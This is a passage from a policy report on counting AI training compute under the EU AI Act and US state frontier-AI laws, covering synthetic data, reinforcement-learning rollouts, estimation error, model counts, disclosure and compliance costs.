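Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest a way to limit this use of publication. They would exclude open resources that a developer obtains free from others, but suggest that regulators might still count a resource the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before the new model's development began. The developer in this example would then stay at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP even if it published the data shortly before starting work on the model. Publishing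 after development had begun should not lower the count either, because the exemption covers resources that already exist.

Their rule would give different totals for identical models. An unrelated company that downloaded the same data and trained the same model would count only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is defensible because the second company did not generate the data, but it makes the total reflect how much compute each company used, and so a poorer guide to what its model can do. A developer could also avoid the rule by publishing its data earlier. With a six-month cut-off, data released seven months before development began would be exempt.

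It is unclear how publishing synthetic data affects the count under the state laws. If a state regulator counted synthetic data as part of the original training run, nothing in the shared sentence would exempt data the developer later published. In that case, publication would lower the larger model's EU total to 8.8 × 10^25 but leave its U.S. total at 1.08 × 10^26.

### Causes of divergence, ranked by size

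For the larger model, estimation error could cause the most divergence. An error of 30 percent could change the EU total by 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in either direction. The next largest causes are recomputation at 2.4 × 10^25, synthetic data at 2.0 × 10^25, rollouts at 1.6 × 10^25 and reward-model training at 0.5 × 10^25. Reinforcement-learning updates took 1.2 × 10^25 but cause no divergence, because the current laws all count them.

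The largest item does not necessarily matter most legally. Recomputation is not counted when the developer and regulator both use the architectural formula. Synthetic data accounts for the entire gap between the natural readings of the rules, which give 1.08 × 10^26 operations in the EU and 8.8 × 10^25 in the US states.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example, generating synthetic data takes one third as much compute as pre-training, which is higher even than phi-4's share of about 25 percent. At phi-4's share, the EU total would be 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10 percent, it would be 9.4 × 10^25, and counting synthetic data would no longer change the model's status in the United States. If the developer discarded more of the output and so had to generate 50 trillion tokens with the same model, synthetic data would take 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and become the largest item.

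Rollout compute is just as sensitive to how many attempts the developer discards. *Reuse your FLOPs* notes that a developer that needs several attempts to get a correct solution uses compute on all of them. If the developer sampled ten tokens for every one it trained on, instead of four, rollouts would take 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The natural state total would then be 1.12 × 10^26, above the threshold even without synthetic data.

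The example also leaves out the extra forward pass that some developers run through a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model used to keep reinforcement learning from changing it too much. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this pass. If a reference model of the same size processed every rollout, it would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On the reading that includes rollouts, this pass should count too, which would raise the natural state total to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

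Scoring could have a similar effect. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters used existing language models as judges when training a model for legal and other professional work. Extracting the factual claims from a single rollout took several calls to a judge. A developer that relies on existing judges may have no reward-model training to exclude, but running the judges can take a lot of compute. If a judge with 400 billion parameters read every rollout once, it would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to both natural totals.

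Experiments also show that the best way to divide a reinforcement-learning compute budget depends on the scoring method. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems, dividing the same budget in different ways. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the divisions with the highest training rewards used about 72 percent of the budget for updates when simple rules scored the answers. They used about 44 percent when process reward models graded the individual steps of a solution, because scoring took up part of the budget.

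Updates account for 43 percent of the 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP that the hypothetical developer spends on rollouts and updates. If that share were 72 percent, updates would take 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and rollouts 0.8 × 10^25. The total would still be 8.8 × 10^25, but excluding rollouts would reduce it only to 8.0 × 10^25. The experiments are weak evidence about models of this size because Wilhelm and Kao tested models with no more than 7 billion parameters, updated only small added components, and sampled two answers per problem. They do not claim that any one split between rollouts and updates is best in general.

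The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column ranks only the stages that the current laws might treat differently, so it leaves out pre-training, updates and estimation error.

| Changed assumption | Natural state total | Natural EU total | Largest disputed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Recomputation, 2.4 × 10^25 |
| The generator has 50 billion parameters | 8.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | Recomputation, 2.4 × 10^25 |
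| The generator writes 50 trillion tokens | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.38 × 10^26 | Synthetic data, 5.0 × 10^25 |
| The developer recomputes a quarter of each forward pass | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Synthetic data, 2.0 × 10^25 |
| The model samples 50 trillion tokens and learns from 5 trillion | 1.12 × 10^26 | 1.32 × 10^26 | Rollouts, 4.0 × 10^25 |
| The model learns from all 20 trillion sampled tokens | 1.24 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 | Recomputation, 3.6 × 10^25 |
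| A reference model processes every rollout | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.24 × 10^26 | Recomputation, 2.4 × 10^25 |
| A judge with 400 billion parameters reads every rollout once | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.24 × 10^26 | Recomputation, 2.4 × 10^25 |

In four of these cases, heavier reinforcement learning brings the model under the state laws without any dispute over synthetic data. In the case with the smaller generator, both natural totals stay below 10^26.

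The ranking would change if one company had done the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. Counting the first company's compute toward the second company's total would then add 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than any disputed stage in the table.

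## What estimates and disclosures show about real models

Most models with a public compute estimate are far enough from a threshold that the choice of counting rule would not change their status. Uncertainty in the estimates is a bigger problem, because for many closed models the margin of error is larger than the difference between the totals the rules produce.

### Counts of models above 10^25 and 10^26

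Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is a baseline rather than a count of the models on the market in December 2026. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule them out.

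The quality of each estimate depends on what the developer published. Meta disclosed the parameter count and dataset size of Llama 3.1 405B, so Epoch AI could use the architectural formula. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from the training hardware and duration and estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Many developers publish neither kind of information. For their models, Epoch AI uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

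When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the known total was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Eight entries have no training-compute figure. They include the reasoning models o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also gain from computing for longer before they answer, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Epoch AI lists them because they probably build on models above 10^25 FLOP and their developers had enough chips.

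The next table shows how much some of the totals would have to change before the model crossed the nearest threshold.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Nearest threshold | Change needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Known total | 10^25 | +27 percent |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size | 10^25 | −9 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 10^26 | +56 percent |
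| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative comparison with other Claude models | 10^26 | −33 percent |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements | 10^26 | −78 percent |

Epoch AI's totals leave out synthetic data, so a rule that counts it can only raise them. If synthetic data added a quarter of pre-training compute, as it did for phi-4, a model would move above 10^26 only if its total was already more than about 8 × 10^25. No model on the list has an estimate between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, so going by the central estimates, the addition would not have changed any listed model's status under the American threshold. It would bring Qwen2.5 72B to 9.9 × 10^24, just short of the EU threshold.

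Estimation error could change more of these results. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26. Its wider database labels an estimate "confident" if it should be accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 30. A model with a "confident" estimate of 5 × 10^25 could therefore have been trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

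The count also depends on what makes something a separate model. The list leaves out fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B but has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If that is right, the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat them all as one model with a growing compute total.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

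In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by 2028. They estimated that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they averaged 6.3-fold growth from historical data and 3.4-fold from a separate analysis, giving the lower figure three times the weight. They assumed that 40 percent of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

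| End of year | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) | Above 10^27: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models, already the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brought the number of models with estimates above 10^26 to three, also the bottom of the forecast range. These counts are compatible with the forecast, but testing its figures for 2026 would require a new count, and many developers do not publish the necessary information.

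Kumar and Manning's checks give their model less support than they appear to. The model's intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those years. Their median for 2024 was 23 AI models above 10^25, against an observed 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest AI model to match GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of about 10 and a high one of about 80. The middle projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The database is also incomplete, with compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it records for 2023.

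The compute used in the largest training runs is especially hard to track. In 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, so it apparently had no firm estimate above that for any model released that year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, one in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly, or outsiders do not know how large they are.

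The forecast allows a rough estimate of how many models the counting rules could affect. Its medians put 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the forecast roughly assumes, about five are above 8 × 10^25. If generating synthetic data used as large a share of compute as it did for phi-4, which is unusually high, counting it would bring those five above the American threshold of 10^26. If it used 10 percent of pre-training compute, about two would cross the threshold.

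A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold should select for scrutiny.

### How developers now divide their compute

Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reasoning techniques then made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could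 get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, which raises post-training's share of the cost from 1 to 9 percent.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data, and OpenAI was short of time because competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

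GPT-4.5 could be on either side of the American threshold. The benchmark method puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the $200 million in Epoch AI's illustration suggests a higher total. The same article gives Grok 4's training cost as about $500 million, or roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, and at that price $200 million would pay for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5 below it, a state law would cover the older model but not the more capable one that replaced it.

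A larger total does not guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not show it to be markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides some of the best evidence on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used one fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. During 8,000 steps of this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent.

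*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, reports a much higher share. It claims that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is second-hand evidence about one specialised model, and it does not support the post's broader claim that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at the leading developers. But a company that modified another developer's model using more compute than its pre-training took would be well past the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a provider.

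Some developers still do very little post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, gives a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, of which post-training took 3.6 × 10^20, or about 0.6 percent.

| Model | Stage | Compute compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models before late 2024 | All post-training | About 1 percent |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | Under 1 percent |
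| o1 | Reasoning training | Probably under 10 percent |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20 percent |
| phi-4 | Generating synthetic data | About 25 percent |
| Composer 1.5 | Reinforcement learning | Over 100 percent, by a second-hand account |

Post-training can add a lot to the total. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations, post-training that uses 1 percent as much compute brings the total to 8.1 × 10^25. At 20 percent the total is 9.6 × 10^25, and at 100 percent it is 1.6 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. An estimate that covers only pre-training would be 8 × 10^25 in all three cases.

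In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A reasoning-training stage that began at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months would catch up in less than a year. However, Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much longer than a year, and it has elsewhere called the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin".

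### What developers disclose

Some developers publish a total and explain how they calculated it, but the clearest examples are far below the thresholds for systemic risk and frontier models. *EngGPT2* gives chip-hours, an assumed peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second per chip, and measured utilisation, and it reports post-training separately. It concludes that the model is general-purpose under the AI Act but does not pose systemic risk. The total is below the Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, so the classification may be more cautious than necessary.

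Using the Commission's hardware formula, Chen and colleagues report 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Thomson. This is 2.2 times what 30 percent utilisation would give, which implies utilisation of about 66 percent. That percentage is above the usual range, perhaps because it measures how much of the time the chips were busy. The Commission does not define "GPU utilisation", so the term would allow this measure.

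Thomson's total also appears to leave out the pre-training of Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that Thomson Reuters started from. The effect of this omission in the EU depends on whether the company's changes made it a provider. The company's own training stays below the one-third mark if Qwen's training took more than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 billion active parameters, Qwen would reach that level after about 13.5 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a recent large model. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Qwen's total, the substitute mark for an ordinary general-purpose model would apply. Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is about 14 times that mark.

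The leading developers have disclosed much less about how they divide their compute. In 2025, Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. They based much of their advice to the Commission on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

The laws do little to make training-compute totals public. California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which a developer can include in the system card, the safety document that usually accompanies a release. The report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but need not give its training compute. Publishing a report implies that the developer considers the model above 10^26 operations, though a cautious developer might publish one anyway.

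In the EU, the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form with a field for training compute. Providers fill in the form for regulators, who can request it, but do not have to publish it. Providers also send their notifications to the Commission. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but the list need not include compute totals or the methods used to count them.

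*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, sets a more demanding standard for voluntary disclosure. To meet its compute indicator, developers must disclose the compute of the final training run across all stages and describe their method. They can give the total to one significant figure, which is precise enough to compare most models but not to apply a threshold. For example, 9.6 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 both round to 1 × 10^26, though only the second exceeds it.

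### What outside estimates cannot settle

Outsiders can estimate pre-training compute reasonably well when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. They have much less information about the compute used for synthetic data, discarded rollouts and other activities on which the counting rules differ.

Company accounts show how much compute these estimates may leave out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The OpenAI figure is an estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, published their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

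OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Under the EU guidelines, most of the experiments would not count, but the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training would. If a tenth of the remaining $4.5 billion had gone into generating such data, it would have cost $450 million, almost as much as the final runs. The accounts do not separate these activities, so an outsider can't tell whether the real share was close to zero or much larger.

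Even if the exact chip-hours were known, estimates of reinforcement learning compute would vary widely, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Across both ranges, the same chip-hours could correspond to compute totals that differ by a factor of 20.

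Regulators can request records that outsiders never see, but they too depend largely on what companies tell them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

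## What compliance costs and who bears them

Developers do most of the counting, since regulators depend largely on what companies tell them. Counting means logging operations, choosing an estimation method and deciding how to read unclear rules. The duties that apply once a total crosses a threshold, such as risk assessments and incident reports, are a separate and probably much larger expense. The main published estimates cover these duties, with or without counting. No study appears to measure the cost of counting alone.

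A developer that trains a dense model on public data can count its compute with little work, because it needs only the parameter count and the number of tokens. Counting takes more work when reinforcement learning runs on the same chips as activities that a rule excludes, or when data and weights come from another company. It also takes more work when the total is near a threshold, because the developer may need legal advice as well as engineering work.

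### Records that would answer every rule

Unlike the EU guidelines, the counting sentence in the state laws does not prescribe any records. A developer that keeps the records listed in the next table could calculate its compute total under any current rule, and under most of the disputed readings, without measuring anything twice.

| Record | What to note | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
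| Compute by stage | Separate totals for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning updates, rollouts, scoring, reward models, experiments, evaluations and recomputation | Which stages count |
| Type of arithmetic | Floating-point and integer operations, with the number format | Whether integer operations count in the EU, and which peak speed to use |
| Synthetic data | Generating model and its size, tokens generated, tokens kept, batches that failed, date of any publication | Whether discarded, failed or public data count |
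| Provenance of weights | Source of any reused weights, their known or estimated compute, who made each later change | Cumulation and the status of outside modifiers |
| Estimation method | Formula, inputs, definition of utilisation, range of error | Whether the estimate is within the EU's 30 percent margin |
| Dates and plans | Planned total, each revised estimate, start of training, each release | When notice is due and when duties begin |

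Most of these facts are easy to log during training and hard to reconstruct later. Suppose a developer kept 2 trillion synthetic tokens from a generator with 500 billion parameters but did not record how many it discarded. If it discarded half of the output, generation took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it discarded 90 percent, generation took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold even before counting the compute used for training.

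According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not expressly cover compute logs, but a developer could reasonably keep them for the same period.

### When notice is due and duties begin

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions with a deadline tied directly to the compute total. The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met, whichever comes first. If on 1 March a provider settles on a plan to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it must give notice by 15 March, even if training starts in April.

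A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep monitoring its compute. If it later decides, even after release, to add enough training to pass that threshold, then under the Commission's approach the two-week notification period will usually run from that decision, because that is when the provider learns it will meet the threshold.

The state laws attach a developer's status to the start of training but most of its paperwork to release. California shows the difference clearly:

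| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Provider estimates the total and gives notice if it will exceed 10^25 | Developer needs an estimate in practice, because intended compute counts, but files no notice of it |
| Training | Provider monitors compute and gives notice if the forecast changes | Developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model planned to exceed 10^26 |
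| Release | Systemic-risk duties already apply if the model has crossed the threshold | Transparency report is due before or at release |
| After release | Monitoring continues, and later training adds to the total | Incident reports are due within 15 days, and a substantially modified version needs a new transparency report |

A California developer can have frontier status for months before it releases a model and its first transparency report is due. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. These two duties apply whether or not it releases a model.

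Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. Providers that were training a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, and planned to release it later, had only two weeks to notify the Commission.

### Penalties for error

The maximum penalty for an undercount is far higher in the EU than in the US states. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €20 million could in principle be fined up to €15 million, or three quarters of a year's turnover.

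If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine the provider and designate the model on its own initiative. The provider's duties then run from when the model met the condition, so the provider may already have missed months of required work. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the circumstances and may treat commitments under the code of practice as mitigating.

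State penalties are much lower, and legislators cut them during negotiations. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois has the same limits as New York, and only its Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

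On a natural reading, the states would penalise a developer for the missing report or framework, since the counting sentence does not make miscounting a separate offence. One wrong total could still lead to several violations if it caused the developer to miss several documents. California excuses false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the safety framework if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but this exception would not obviously protect a developer that published nothing because it had miscounted.

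### Contesting a classification

An EU provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it gives notice, that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider bears the burden of proof and should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The argument may be easier for a model only slightly above 10^25 FLOP, because the legal test compares it with the most advanced models at the time, and their capabilities keep rising.

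Contesting has limited value while the Commission decides, because the provider's duties continue. A successful challenge ends them only from the date the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A provider cannot base a challenge on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a systemic risk that still exists.

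A different procedure applies when the Commission has individually designated a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider must wait at least six months before requesting reassessment and must give new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The state definitions create no presumption that a developer could rebut. A developer can dispute the total, but once the total exceeds 10^26, showing that the model is weak or harmless does not help. The developer would probably have to raise a counting dispute as a defence to enforcement. New York's Department of Financial Services could create a procedure for raising it earlier, since DWT reports that the department has rulemaking as well as enforcement powers.

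### What the cost evidence measures

The closest official estimate comes from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the 2025 export rule. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reporting under the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

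Rinehart (2025), in the American Enterprise Institute article *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided those hours among 15 companies to get 333 each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California impact assessment he cites, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million, so the paperwork would add about 0.03 percent to that cost. With only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, which would add about 0.1 percent.

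Even this small figure includes more than the cost of counting compute. The survey would also have covered large computing clusters, cybersecurity, ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. BIS did not break the hours down by task.

Industry groups thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, argues that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work but offers no alternative. CCIA's more useful complaint was about the counting rule, in which BIS had defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. CCIA found this definition unclear and asked for a list of excluded activities and consistent guidance on measuring compute.

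Rinehart gives two reasons to distrust all such figures. He reports that Congress's audit office reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 and found large errors in both directions, including one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He also finds that agencies often rely on the judgement of individual analysts and rarely check the result afterwards.

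His own alternative is even weaker. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the first-year work under the BIS rule, and they gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. None of these estimates is based on a company's records. He concludes that official figures are probably too low, but for this rule one estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it.

In Europe, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written during the final negotiations, estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of total investment for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The memo used an earlier draft of the duties and argued for stricter rules. Like the BIS estimate, its estimate provides little information about counting. If the smallest models have the highest percentage, as expected when much of the cost is fixed, their relative burden is about 19 times that of the largest.

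The Commission's consultation of April and May 2025 is better evidence of how officials thought about the compliance burden than of how large that burden is. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed treating text and image models above 10^22 FLOP as general-purpose. It preferred compute to benchmarks partly because many developers would have to check the criterion and needed a simple one. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, on the ground that some of the reference models came from academic and non-profit researchers and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

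At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that change raised the threshold from about $10,000 of compute to about $100,000, which probably exempted many small developers. The Commission says it took responses into account, but the guidelines do not summarise what respondents said about cost or estimate the burden in hours or euros.

California's legislative analysis shows that lawmakers reduced the burden by raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropping compulsory audits, and simplifying the report required of smaller frontier developers. None of these changes reduces the work of counting compute.

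The largest figure in the debate is CCIA's estimate that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it can't show what a shared counting method would save.

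### Large developers, small developers and modifiers

The burden is probably small for the biggest companies. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run already tracks its chips closely, if only to control costs. BIS described the companies its rule would reach as well-resourced technology firms and expected no significant effect on small ones. Even the highest figure Rinehart cites, an outside executive's guess of $815,500 a year for the whole BIS rule, is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a run.

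The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP can cover smaller companies. At the same price per FLOP, that much compute costs about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A company with a dozen engineers may need much the same logs and legal advice as one with thousands. The cap on EU fines also has a fixed minimum, which is larger relative to a small company's revenue.

This problem is worst for companies that modify other developers' models. When a modifier can't find or estimate the original model's compute, the EU applies a substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models. That much compute costs roughly $33,000, the price of about 333 hours of legal work at the rate above. A small company could therefore spend as much on establishing its status as on training. Publishing the original model's total compute would remove much of that cost.

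Open-model developers also lose more by crossing 10^25 in the EU. Below that threshold, a qualifying open release is exempt from the technical-documentation duties, and a foreign provider need not appoint a representative in the EU. Models in the systemic-risk class lose both exemptions. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the US proposal to assign reporting to whoever possesses a model suits open-source projects badly because they often have no single owner.

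*The Limits of Thresholds*, a statement by the Canadian AI company Cohere, adds that uncertainty over how to calculate FLOP could encourage developers to game a threshold, and that models on either side of it may face uneven scrutiny. Cohere has a commercial interest in the rules, but the concern is plausible. A company with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has to forecast the compute for each new round of training, while one at 10^24 can largely ignore the threshold.

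State law imposes less on smaller developers because its compute threshold is higher than the EU's and it also has a revenue test. Its larger costs fall on big companies. These include an annual outside audit in Illinois from 2028 and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, assessments that fund New York's oversight. The burden of counting compute therefore seems small for the largest developers and potentially significant for small companies near the EU thresholds, but there are no published figures on how many such companies exist or what they spend.

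### Reporting the highest total

A developer can avoid much of the legal analysis by counting all compute once and using the highest total in every jurisdiction. The cheapest way to start is to calculate the maximum its chips could have performed. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so fewer than 300 such chips could not have reached 10^25 FLOP in a year, and fewer than 3,000 could not have reached 10^26. The developer would still have to add compute from earlier years and the compute used to train reused weights or generate data elsewhere, but it may never need to separate the compute used in each stage.

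If a company's highest estimate of its training compute is above a threshold, the company needs to limit what that estimate includes. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024. If operations were proportional to spending, a company with the same pattern and a final run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 2 × 10^25 by including all of its research. The highest useful estimate includes only compute that would count under some rule or a serious reading of one, which excludes unrelated projects and purely diagnostic tests.

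For the hypothetical large model examined earlier, that approach gives 1.37 × 10^26 operations, compared with 8.8 × 10^25 on the natural reading of the state laws. The higher figure brings the developer under the state laws but does not change its position in the EU, where the model is already far above the threshold. The extra work may be modest, because a developer that already complies with the EU rules can reuse much of what it does for the Commission. CSIS finds that the state and EU regimes share four core measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A large developer would also take on the Illinois audit and New York's assessments.

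Over-reporting also affects other companies. If a developer reports an EU total of 1.37 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^26, the one-third threshold at which an outside modifier normally becomes a provider rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25. A company that modified the model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then fall below the threshold instead of above it. Inflated totals would also make it harder for regulators to compare models or judge whether a threshold is set at the right level.

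Using the broad count is much less attractive just below the EU threshold. A developer whose narrow total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP and whose broad total is 1.1 × 10^25 would be voluntarily taking on continuous risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties, and an open release would lose its exemptions. The developer therefore has good reason to pay for the narrower count and to record why it chose that interpretation. It can still use the broad total internally as a warning that a little more training or a different interpretation would change its status.

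## Proposals for a common counting method

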